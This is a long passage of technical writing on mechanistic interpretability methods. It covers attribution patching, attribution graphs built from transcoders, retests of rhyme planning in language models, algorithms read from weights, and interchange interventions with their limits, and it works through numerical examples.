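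A successful control shows that a method can produce an effect somewhere, but it does not rule out a backup for the component under study. For example, someone who ablated GPT-2 Small's name movers could show that the same procedure destroys the behaviour when applied to other heads, but would still be wrong to conclude that the name movers do nothing.

After the steering failed, Han and colleagues tried replacing the whole vector in a column. When the model was about to mention one candidate, they inserted the vector from just before it mentioned another. The model then mentioned the other candidate in 70.0 per cent of cases, compared with 8.6 per cent when the inserted vector came from a random position. Random noise of the same size almost never had this effect. This is good evidence that the vector controls the next mention. However, they note that the result is close to what one would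 expect, because the vector just before a word must contain whatever later layers need to produce that word.

The swap hardly affected the eventual answer, which changed in 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent without any intervention. Han and colleagues do not conclude that the answer is independent of the swapped vector, because they had not decided in advance how small a change would count as no effect, and they had no positive control showing that such a swap can change the answer at all.

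## Working out causal effects from gradients and weights

Patching requires a separate run of the network for each component tested. But the weights determine how the output is computed from any activation, so researchers who have them can sometimes calculate the effect of a change without making it. This takes little computation when the change is small. Researchers have worked out whole algorithms this way only in networks far smaller than a language model.

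### Attribution patching

The gradient of an output measure m with respect to an activation a, written ∂m/∂a, is the rate at which m changes as a changes. Training requires gradients, so standard software can compute them for every activation in a single pass backwards from the output. In 2023 Neel Nanda proposed a method he called attribution patching, which uses these gradients to estimate the results of activation patching.

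Let a be an activation on "The keys to the cabinet" and a′ the same component's activation on "The key to the cabinet". If m changed at a constant rate between the two values, then

m(a′) = m(a) + (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a,

with the gradient computed at a. The estimated effect of the patch is therefore

(a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a,

the replacement activation minus the original, times the gradient. For a component with many activations, such as the output of an attention head, one computes this product for each and adds them up. (The indirect effect, as Mueller and colleagues define it, has the opposite sign, because they subtract the patched result from the normal one.)

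Each pair of sentences takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components the researcher compares. For 1,000 pairs and the 3,072 numbers in the last column of Pythia-70m, that is 3,000 passes, while patching each number separately would take about three million runs.

The estimate is good where m changes at a nearly constant rate. Suppose a affects the verb only through one unit with an S-shaped curve, s(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and m = 10 × s(a). If a is 0.2 and a′ is −0.2, the gradient at a is 2.475 and the estimate is −0.4 × 2.475 = −0.99. Patching would lower m from 5.50 to 4.50, a change of −1.00.

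Now suppose that a is 6 and a′ is −6. At 6 the unit is saturated, meaning so close to its maximum that small changes in a hardly affect it. The gradient is 0.0247, so the estimate is −12 × 0.0247 = −0.30. Patching would lower m from 9.98 to 0.02, so the estimate misses 97 per cent of the effect.

Attention heads can saturate too. If a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, a slight change to its query barely alters the attention shares, although a different query might send the attention elsewhere. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) therefore recompute the shares exactly when they estimate the effect of a query or key, and use gradients only for the later steps. An activation can also affect the output along two paths in opposite directions, so that a small error in either estimate can be larger than the net effect. Kramár and colleagues address this cancellation by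 blocking the gradient through one layer at a time.

A more general correction comes from integrated gradients, a method of 2017 for measuring how much each input contributes to a network's output. Instead of using the gradient at a alone, one averages it over the whole path from a to a′:

m(a′) − m(a) = (a′ − a) × (average of ∂m/∂a between a and a′).

Averaging the gradient over the full path gives the exact change, and averaging it at a few points often comes close. In the saturated example, the gradients at five evenly spaced points (4.8, 2.4, 0, −2.4 and −4.8) are 0.081, 0.763, 2.5, 0.763 and 0.081. Their average is 0.837, so the estimate is −10.05, against a true change of −9.95. Marks and colleagues used this kind of correction for sparse feature circuits.

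To save computation, researchers often move many activations along the path together, so the estimate for each activation can differ from the effect of patching it alone. In the three-unit network, one can write the output max(h₁, h₃) as the smaller of 1 and h₁ + h₃ when both units are 0 or 1. After a plural subject the sum is 2, so patching either unit alone to 0 changes nothing. If both move from 1 to 0 together, the output stays at 1 for the first half of the path and then falls as fast as the sum does. The average gradient for each unit is one half, so each receives an estimate of −0.5, although the effect of patching it alone is 0. The two estimates add up to −1, the true effect of patching both, and they reveal two redundant causes that single patches would miss.

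### Small changes and large ones

Mueller and colleagues describe attribution patching as technically not causal, because a gradient does not directly establish counterfactual dependence. That would, in their view, require setting the component to another value and observing what happens. They accept that the gradient's size approximates the component's local impact on the output.

One can reply that a gradient is itself the effect of an intervention, though a very small one:

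∂m/∂a = limit of [m(do(activation = a + ε)) − m(a)] / ε as ε shrinks to 0.

As in patching, a gradient is computed with the input and everything before the component held fixed, while everything after it can change. A shared cause alone therefore cannot produce a nonzero gradient. The unit h₂ in the three-unit network had a correlation of 0.90 with the verb, but its gradient is zero because no connection runs from it to the output.

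This reply is right about the gradient, but Mueller and colleagues' objection still applies to the estimate. Multiplying the gradient by a′ − a assumes that a large change behaves like a small one, which can be badly wrong, as it is for the saturated unit. Researchers commonly use the estimates to rank components and then patch the highest-ranked ones. Patching exposes overestimates but not underestimates, because a saturated component ranks too low to be patched. Kramár and colleagues address this with a method for bounding the probability that important components remain undetected.

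### Importance from a single run

Attribution patching still needs a contrasting input to supply a′. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, do without one. They start from the final column and work backwards, using the fact that every vector in a column is the sum of what was already there and what the heads and neurons add. For each term z in a sum y, they compute

proximity = max(‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖, 0),

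where ‖y‖ is the total of the absolute values of y's entries. A term's importance is its share of the proximity of all the terms. If (3, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (3, 1), their proximities are 3 and 1, so their importances are 75 and 25 per cent. Ferrando and Voita keep the terms above a threshold, go to the columns and layers those came from, and repeat the calculation until they reach the input tokens.

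The method needs only one forward run, on any text. Researchers don't have to write templates for pairs of sentences that differ in a single respect, so they can examine many ordinary predictions. The method can also find components that do the same thing in both sentences of such a pair, which patching between the two sentences misses.

Ferrando and Voita checked the routes against circuits that others had found by patching, including GPT-2 Small's circuit for identifying indirect objects. They then applied the method to Llama 2 and found that heads that attend to the previous token and heads that join pieces of words were important across many kinds of text. Agreement with known circuits is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence that the routes are correct for predictions whose circuits are unknown.

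The method's weakness is that it measures a term's contribution to a sum without accounting for how later layers use that sum. If the next layer uses only the second entry of (3, 1), the term with 25 per cent of the importance is the only one that matters. The method also misses large terms that nearly cancel. The vectors (5, 0), (−4, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (1, 1), and the formula gives the third vector all the importance, even though removing the first would change the sum to (−4, 1). A route is best treated as a list of candidates, like a list of strongly correlated features, although it comes from exact arithmetic on the network's own vectors.

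### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs also describe one run at a time, but their links take account of which inputs each later feature responds to. Such links are hard to calculate because neurons are nonlinear, so one feature's effect on another through a layer of neurons depends on what else is active. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by replacing the neurons.

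Ameisen and colleagues replace the neurons with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer of neurons' output from its input instead of rebuilding the vector it receives. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already built circuits from transcoder features, separating the parts of each circuit that depend on the input from those that do not. In Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer version, a feature reads from the column at one layer and can contribute to the output of the neurons in that layer and every later one. They trained up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

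The 18-layer model with all its neurons replaced still predicted the original model's most likely token on about half of a set of test prompts. The original had completed every prompt in the set correctly, but with less than 80 per cent confidence. This level of agreement is too low for explaining individual outputs, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study.

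1. Run the original model on the prompt and store its attention shares and the numbers by which it rescales each column.
2. Put the transcoder's features in place of the neurons, and hold the stored shares and rescaling numbers fixed.
3. At every token and layer, add an error term equal to the difference between the real neurons' output and the transcoder's prediction.
4. Calculate the strength of the link from each active feature to each later one.
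5. Remove the features and links with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the full graph explains.

After step 3, the local model reproduces the original model's output exactly. This match is not evidence for the features, because the error terms add back whatever the transcoders fail to capture (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026).

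The strength of the link from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t),

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s → t) adds up the products of weights along all the direct paths between them. A source with activation 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the target. Because step 2 removed the remaining curves, the contributions add up exactly to the target's input before its threshold. The weight is also a gradient, the rate at which the target's input changes with the source's activation while the fixed quantities stay fixed.

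In one example, the 18-layer model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". Three main paths in the graph run from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote each word's first letter in the right position, to features that promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph cannot show. Holding the attention shares fixed makes the calculation possible, but it leaves out why a head moved information from one token rather than another.

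A graph consists of calculated predictions about the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues test it by intervening on the original model. They ablate a feature's direction and measure how much other features change. Across pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Influence over all paths also predicted the effect of ablation on the output better than direct links or the features' activations did. They treat the graphs as hypotheses that still need such experiments, since many individual links could be wrong even with a correlation of 0.72.

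### The same output by another mechanism

Two sorting programs can return the same list after quite different steps, and a transcoder can likewise match a layer's output without doing what the layer does. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example, in a note that he calls very preliminary. The original network turns each number in a list into its absolute value:

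yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ),

where ReLU is the common neuron curve that turns negative numbers into zero. A transcoder trained on random lists learns this solution. But when one particular list p, with 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere, made up 5 per cent of the training data, the transcoder also learned a feature that recognises p and writes out p whole.

A version of the feature that outputs p × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) shows why that is wrong. On the input p, the ReLU equals 1, so the feature correctly outputs p. If x₃ falls from 1 to 0.9, the original network lowers only the third output to 0.9, but the feature lowers all three. The transcoder has memorised an example that the network treats like any other. Memorising it reduces the training penalty on active features, because p then activates one feature instead of three.

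Because the two mechanisms have the same output at p but different gradients, Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's gradients and the original layer's. The memorising feature disappeared, though some other features remained slightly distorted. He does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where superposition may blur the gradients.

The sparsity penalty used to train cross-layer transcoders also favors departures from the model's computation. The penalty grows with a feature's activation and with the combined length of all the vectors it writes. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of √2, or about 1.41, while two features that each write one such vector have a total length of 2. The penalty is therefore lower when an early feature writes a later layer's result directly than when the transcoder represents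 the later step.

In the staged circuit for the hierarchical equality task, early transcoder features could write the final answer C as well as the intermediate answers B₁ and B₂. The resulting graph would show C computed directly from the four objects, as in the single-step circuit, although the network computes it from B₁ and B₂. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this failure in a small logical network with known workings, where the transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that matched the network's behaviour.

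Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. Their cross-layer graphs have an average path length of 2.3 links, compared with 3.7 for graphs from single-layer transcoders. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer graph contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph reduces to features in the first layer. Much of the chain is repetition, and removing it makes the graph easier to read. But the single-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and if the model does work that way, the shorter graph is inaccurate.

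Transcoders that each match their own layer well may still work poorly together. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction (how well a transcoder predicts the neurons' output) from replacement (how well the whole model predicts text with the transcoders installed). Transcoders fell between two models built from a sparse selection of neurons on reconstruction, but did substantially worse than every neuron-based model in the comparison on replacement. Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoders better than neurons on all their measures, but their neuron baseline simply set small activations to zero.

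### Retests of rhyme planning

The best-known finding from attribution graphs is that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before writing the line. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added a second line ending in "rabbit". They used the graph to trace this word to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these features and injected one for "green", the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, injecting a planned word made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined.

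Neither the model nor its transcoder is public, so other researchers looked for the same mechanism in open models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could read the coming rhyme from the vector at the line break, more clearly in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced this vector with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing it at the best layer made the second line take the other rhyme 63 per cent of the time (95% confidence interval 48 to 78). The replacement had almost no effect in the other models, which kept relying on the last word of the first line. In most of the models, then, the vector at the line break contained information about the rhyme that the model did not use there.

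In Gemma, information about the rhyme reached the line break through a small group of attention heads. Patching any one head had no effect, and patching the three that attended most strongly to the rhyming word had almost none, but patching the top five produced the other rhyme 46 per cent of the time. An earlier paper, *What's the plan?* (2026), steered rhymes in models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. According to Ma and Rui, it also found that the relevant information stays at the last word in most of them.

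Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, came closer to the original method by steering with transcoder features in four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word's feature at the line break had a strong effect, but only on the next word. In one setting, the new line began with the injected word in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end did not change. Jacopin chose the features because they promote particular words, so this result alone could not rule out a plan stored in some other form.

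Jacopin therefore ran a further test in Gemma 2 2B without using features, patching the whole vector at the line break, at every layer, between poems that differed only in the rhyming word just before it. The new line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the patch. The test could have detected a rate of about 1.4 per cent. Jacopin presents this as a limit on where the original finding applies, not a refutation.

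In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that a model plans a rhyme only if it settles on the rhyme early and chooses the preceding words to lead up to it, for example by writing "hunger" and "starving" in order to end with "rabbit". They changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line in Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The larger models adopted the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, while the largest ordinarily rhymes successfully about 60 per cent of the time. But the words the models wrote before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original words did, since models steered towards the new rhyme were equally likely to produce it after either set of words.

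They found clearer evidence of planning for a single word. After "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" are active in the 14-billion-parameter model, and it writes "an". Setting these features to zero reduced the probability of "an", and multiplying them by five helped correct models that had wrongly chosen "a".

Some capable models therefore do not form a plan at the line break. Size alone does not explain the difference, since a model with 27 billion parameters relied on the line break while one with 70 billion did not. Even the Gemma result confirms only part of the original claim, because Ma and Rui showed where that model gets the rhyme from but did not show that it composes the line to fit the rhyme.

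### Reading an algorithm from the weights

Gradients and attribution graphs start from a particular run, but weights are the same in every run, so an algorithm read from them can cover all inputs. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) recovered such an algorithm from a one-layer transformer that does modular addition, which here means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually learned to answer the others too.

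The first step was visible in the table that assigns each number its vector. Each coordinate of the vector, as a function of the number, consisted almost entirely of waves of a few frequencies. For each frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network works as follows.

1. The table turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), the positions of two hands on a clock.
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values and combine the products, which gives the position of a hand turned by both amounts:
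   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights score every candidate answer c by
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. The network adds up the scores from all its frequencies and chooses the highest.

The score in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 only if c is the right answer. With just one frequency, however, some wrong answers would score almost as high. The network in the main experiment used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and this wrong answer scores 1.4.

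The waves in the table and in the output weights are visible without running the network. For the multiplication in step 2, the researchers also fitted formulas to the neurons' activations, and they confirmed the whole account by ablating frequencies. But once the algorithm is known, we can predict the effects of many changes to the network with simple arithmetic. For example, without frequency 14, the right answer should score 4 and the answer that is wrong by 8 should score 0.4.

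A researcher cannot infer which algorithm a network uses from the task alone. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that some networks trained on modular addition use what they called the pizza algorithm instead of the clock algorithm.

### Two accounts of group multiplication

In a harder case, careful researchers inferred different algorithms from the same kind of network. The network's task is to combine two members of a group, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five cards, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

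Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix, a square table of numbers, chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining rearrangements. The network multiplies the matrices for a and b and scores each candidate c by the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, of

M(a) M(b) M(c)⁻¹.

For the simplest matrices of this kind, the trace is the number of cards that end up where they started. If c is right, undoing it returns all five cards to their original places, so the trace is 5. Undoing any other candidate returns at most three. The clock algorithm works the same way, but with turns of a clock hand instead of rearrangements.

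Stander and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained on the same task and found no matrix multiplication. On their account, neurons respond to cosets, such as the set of all rearrangements that move the second card to the fourth position. If one rearrangement does that and the next moves the card in fourth position to the first, the two together must move the second card to the first position. That fact excludes 96 of the 120 candidates, and enough facts of this kind determine the answer.

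*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the dispute to show why the field needs standards for choosing between explanations, since both accounts appeared valid but their mechanisms contradict each other. One candidate is the compact proof (Gross et al., 2024), which uses an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy for the network.

We can prove how accurate a small network is without understanding it by running it on every input, which for five cards means 14,400 pairs. An explanation can shorten the work if we use it to divide the weights into a part that follows the proposed algorithm and a remainder. Suppose the proposed algorithm always scores the right answer at least 2 points above every other. If we calculate that the remainder can change any score by at most 0.8, then the remainder can reduce the lead by at most 1.6, and the network must answer correctly on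 every input. If the calculated limit were 1.5 instead, the proof would guarantee nothing, even if the network were always right.

The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, because the calculation allows for everything the explanation leaves out. But a poor explanation leaves out a lot, which makes the guarantee weak. Gross and colleagues tested 102 ways of constructing proofs on 151 small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees.

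In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied this standard to networks trained on the five-card group. Neither earlier account yielded a useful guarantee on its own. The team found further structure in the weights and used it to partly unify the two accounts. Proofs based on the team's explanation took about a third as long as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks.

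This is good evidence that both earlier accounts were incomplete, but not that they were entirely false. The guarantee may have failed for the other 55 per cent of networks because they work differently or because the calculation was too cautious. A tight guarantee also doesn't rule out a rival explanation that would support an equally good guarantee. But a successful proof covers every possible input, which no sample of recordings or patches could do. It provides causal knowledge without replacing any activations, by calculating how each value in the network depends on the ones before it.

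### Why the method has not scaled

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) observes that most attempts to recover a network's full algorithm have concerned toy models trained on mathematical tasks, such as modular addition, greatest common divisors and finite groups. Researchers can use the existing theory of these tasks to work out what to look for. For example, someone who knows trigonometry can recognise waves in a table of weights. There is no comparable theory of what a model needs to continue a poem.

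Small deviations from the proposed algorithm accumulate, and a proof has to allow for their worst combination at every step. Gross and colleagues identified this as a main obstacle even in their small transformers. Checking every input instead is infeasible, because Pythia-70m's vocabulary of 50,304 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues tried an intermediate approach, examining the weights between transcoder features independently of any particular prompt. Many strong weights connected features with no apparent relation, an effect they call interference. When they multiplied each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features were active together in ordinary text, the connections made more sense. But this reintroduces correlations and sometimes makes connections with tiny weights prominent.

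The weights were much clearer in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, kept only the features active on at least ten of them, and found that most of the weights among these features were interpretable. For instance, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 directly promotes answers ending in 5. The model combines several such rules of thumb, some for the last digit and some for the rough size of the answer. Almost none of its features represent the complete answer before the last layers.

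## Testing a proposed algorithm with interchange interventions

Researchers can rarely read a large model's algorithm from its weights, but they can propose one and test it by intervening on the model. Ordinary activation patching shows whether changing a component changes the output. A proposed algorithm also predicts what the new output will be, and researchers can check that prediction.

### Swapping one step of a calculation

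Suppose that a network adds three whole numbers a, b and c, and that a researcher thinks it does so in two steps:

S = a + b, y = S + c.

The researcher also thinks a group of neurons in the middle of the network holds S. An interchange intervention tests both ideas together.

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It answers 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and store the activations of the chosen neurons. It answers 15.
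3. Make the same swap in the algorithm. S is 9 on the source input and c is 3 on the base input, so the algorithm now gives 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Run the network on the base input again with the stored activations in place, and see whether it answers 12.

If the chosen neurons had no effect, the answer would stay at 6. If they carried everything the output depends on, it would be 15. An answer of 12 agrees with the hypothesis, but this pair of inputs alone cannot confirm it. Neurons that held b + c would also give 12 (1 + 11), and so would neurons that held a + c (2 + 10), because each number is 3 larger in the source than in the base. The source input (4, 6, 8) separates the three possibilities, because the answer would be 13 for a + b, 15 for b + c and 14 for a + c.

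Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network gives the predicted answer, so if it does so for 940 of 1,000 pairs, the accuracy is 94 per cent. As with probes, the score needs a baseline, because a worthless hypothesis may score about 50 per cent on a task with yes-or-no answers.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general theory behind these tests. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if all its predictions are correct under a fixed rule for matching activations to the algorithm's variables. The rule may ignore some activations, group others and treat different values as equivalent. In the adding network, it would ignore neurons that play no part, treat the chosen neurons as one variable, and count two activation patterns as the same if they stand for the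 same sum.

Each activation pattern must stand for only one value of the variable, but a perfect score does not guarantee this. Suppose we hypothesize that the neurons hold the ordered pair (a, b), when they actually hold only the sum. Every predicted answer would be right, even though the neurons could not be holding the pair, because (1, 2) and (2, 1) would produce identical activations.

For a very small task, researchers can test every possible swap. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow the staged algorithm for the hierarchical equality task, using three shapes as the objects. Filling four places with these shapes gives 81 inputs, and so 6,561 pairs for swapping one intermediate variable and 531,441 triples for swapping both from different sources. They report that every swap had the predicted result. In a language model, researchers can test only a sample of swaps,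 and most hypotheses fit imperfectly, so researchers usually speak of approximate abstraction. An average doesn't show where the failures are. The 60 wrong predictions in the example above might be scattered at random, or might include every sum greater than 100. For this reason, Geiger and colleagues allow summaries other than the average, and note that safety may require a perfect fit on some kinds of input but not on others.

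### Distributed alignment search

The test needs a place to make the swap, and the variable may not correspond to any set of neurons. Suppose that the adding network has two neurons in its middle layer, with

n₁ = 0.8S − 0.6c, n₂ = 0.6S + 0.8c, y = 0.2n₁ + 1.4n₂.

The output is always S + c, yet neither neuron holds S. The sum lies along the direction (0.8, 0.6), since 0.8n₁ + 0.6n₂ = S. Swapping different things from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) gives these results:

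| Swapped | n₁ | n₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 4.2 | 6 |
| First neuron | 3.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Second neuron | 0.6 | 10.2 | 14.4 |
| Position along (0.8, 0.6) | 5.4 | 7.8 | 12 |

Only the last swap gives the predicted answer. A researcher who tested single neurons would have rejected a correct hypothesis.

Distributed alignment search, the method Makelov and colleagues used to find their directions in GPT-2 Small, uses training to search for such directions. It rotates the activation vector into new coordinates with a matrix Q and reserves the first few coordinates for the variable. It replaces those coordinates with the ones from the source input, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts Q, but not the network, until the network's answers match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. In the example, the first row of Q would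 become (0.8, 0.6). The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs of inputs not used in training.

In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues studied Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters, using Boundless DAS, an extension of the method that also learns how many coordinates to swap. Alpaca had to say whether a price lay between two bounds, and the researchers tested a few handwritten algorithms for the task. One that matched well had two yes-or-no variables, whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound. For example, if the base question asks whether 5 dollars is between 3 and 8, and the source question asks whether 2 dollars is, swapping the first variable should change the answer from yes to no. Swapping the second should leave it at yes, because 2 and 5 are both below 8, even though the answer to the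 source question is no.

This was one of the first tests of a whole algorithm in a language model of that size. The test could compare only algorithms that somebody had thought of, and Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) observe in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that there is still no systematic way to choose candidates.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis by swapping activations in ways that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true. If some neurons hold only S, their activations on (1, 2, 3) should be interchangeable with those on (0, 3, 7), because S is 3 in both cases. The method makes such swaps throughout the network, fills the connections that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with activations from random inputs, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. Geiger and colleagues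 point out that it never intervenes on the algorithm itself, so it does not check whether changes that should matter under the hypothesis do matter. A false hypothesis can therefore pass. In the earlier network of three units, whose output is the larger of h₁ and h₃, a majority vote of all three units fits every recording. The permitted swaps produce only combinations of activations that also occur when the network runs normally, so the majority vote passes perfectly. An interchange intervention refutes it. If a sentence has h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = 1, and the researcher swaps in h₁ = 0, the majority vote predicts 0 but the network outputs 1.

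### Several algorithms in one network

Interchange interventions are therefore a stricter test, but more than one algorithm can pass them too. Suppose the middle layer of the adding network copies a, b and c, and the output neuron adds the copies. If a researcher treats the copies of a and b as S, the result of every swap will match the two-step algorithm. If another researcher treats the copies of b and c as a variable T = b + c, the result of every swap will match an algorithm that computes T first and then adds a. Both algorithms score 100 per cent, although the network adds all three numbers in a single step.

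Méloux and colleagues studied how common this is in networks so small that a computer can list the candidate explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can compute this function. One computes "x or y" and "x and y", then returns 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "x but not y" and "y but not x", then returns 1 if either is true.

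The researchers searched in two ways. One search started from circuits. They ran every possible part of the network alone and found 85 parts that perfectly computed exclusive or. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, consistent with the neurons that feed into it, and found 45,543 such readings, or about 536 per circuit. The other search started from two candidate algorithms. The researchers tried every way of matching each algorithm's intermediate variables to groups of neurons. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and after removing redundant matches, the researchers had 159 different perfect matches across the two algorithms.

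The 159 matches are stronger evidence than the 45,543 readings against the idea that interventions can show which algorithm a network uses, because all 159 had an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. The 45,543 readings only had to be consistent with how activations in one layer determine those in the next, so interchange interventions might have eliminated some of them. Both counts include cases where the same algorithm fits in different places in the network. These cases are less worrying than a conflict between algorithms, since a network may well contain two copies of the same information.

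The problem worsened as the networks grew. When Méloux and colleagues enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and that of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit counts are too low because the researchers skipped circuits that used nearly the whole network.

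Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A network that learns more tasks has less spare capacity, so a language model, which learns a great many, might have fewer explanations than its size would suggest. Méloux and colleagues accept that small networks may be misleading, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large ones has to show why. They could search only the last few layers of one larger network, which distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, but still found 3,209 working circuits in those layers.

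### Several circuits for one computation

Different circuits can carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a copying task. The models read a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and had to continue with "D". The researchers drew the tokens from four bands, grouped by their frequency in the models' training text, and added a mixed control condition. For each model and condition, they ran an automated search three times. The search removes connections when doing so has little effect on the output and keeps the rest as the circuit. This produced 75 circuits.

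The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger, but these differences did not show that the models process rare words by a special mechanism. Connections found in only one frequency band improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions also showed that a model's internal representations in one band could replace those in another. Repeated searches within a single band gave different circuits, so much of the variation came from the search. When several routes can do the same job, a method that removes connections one at a time keeps only some of them, and small differences in the inputs can affect which ones.

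A check of the method makes this negative finding more credible. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules. Direct ablations showed that the rules relied on different components, and the same procedure detected this difference. In the Pythia models, however, it could have missed advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and it did not test for specialisation among token positions or among features inside a component. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement had similar results.

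The method used to test circuits can hide the disagreement between them. Many studies test a circuit with all the outgoing connections of its components, including those the search removed. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Some of the 85 circuits in the exclusive-or network may likewise be different subsets of one redundant mechanism. Redundancy cannot fully explain the multiplicity, however, because two algorithms with different intermediate steps both fitted the network perfectly.

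### Non-linear alignment maps

Distributed alignment search only rotates the activations. The definition of causal abstraction permits any reversible transformation, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with this freedom every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it. They call the transformation an alignment map. The proof makes five assumptions:

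- the possible inputs can be listed one after another, as strings of text can;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses any information about the input;
- in every layer, for each possible output, some activations would produce it;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
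- the network gives the right answers.

Sutter and colleagues argue that the first four hold at least approximately for typical language models. For example, they prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second, if one ignores numerical rounding.

The proof works because the map can compute the algorithm's variables itself. Every layer still encodes the whole input, so the map can recover the input, compute any variable in the algorithm, and put the result in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the inverse map can produce activations that make the network output the answer the algorithm predicts.

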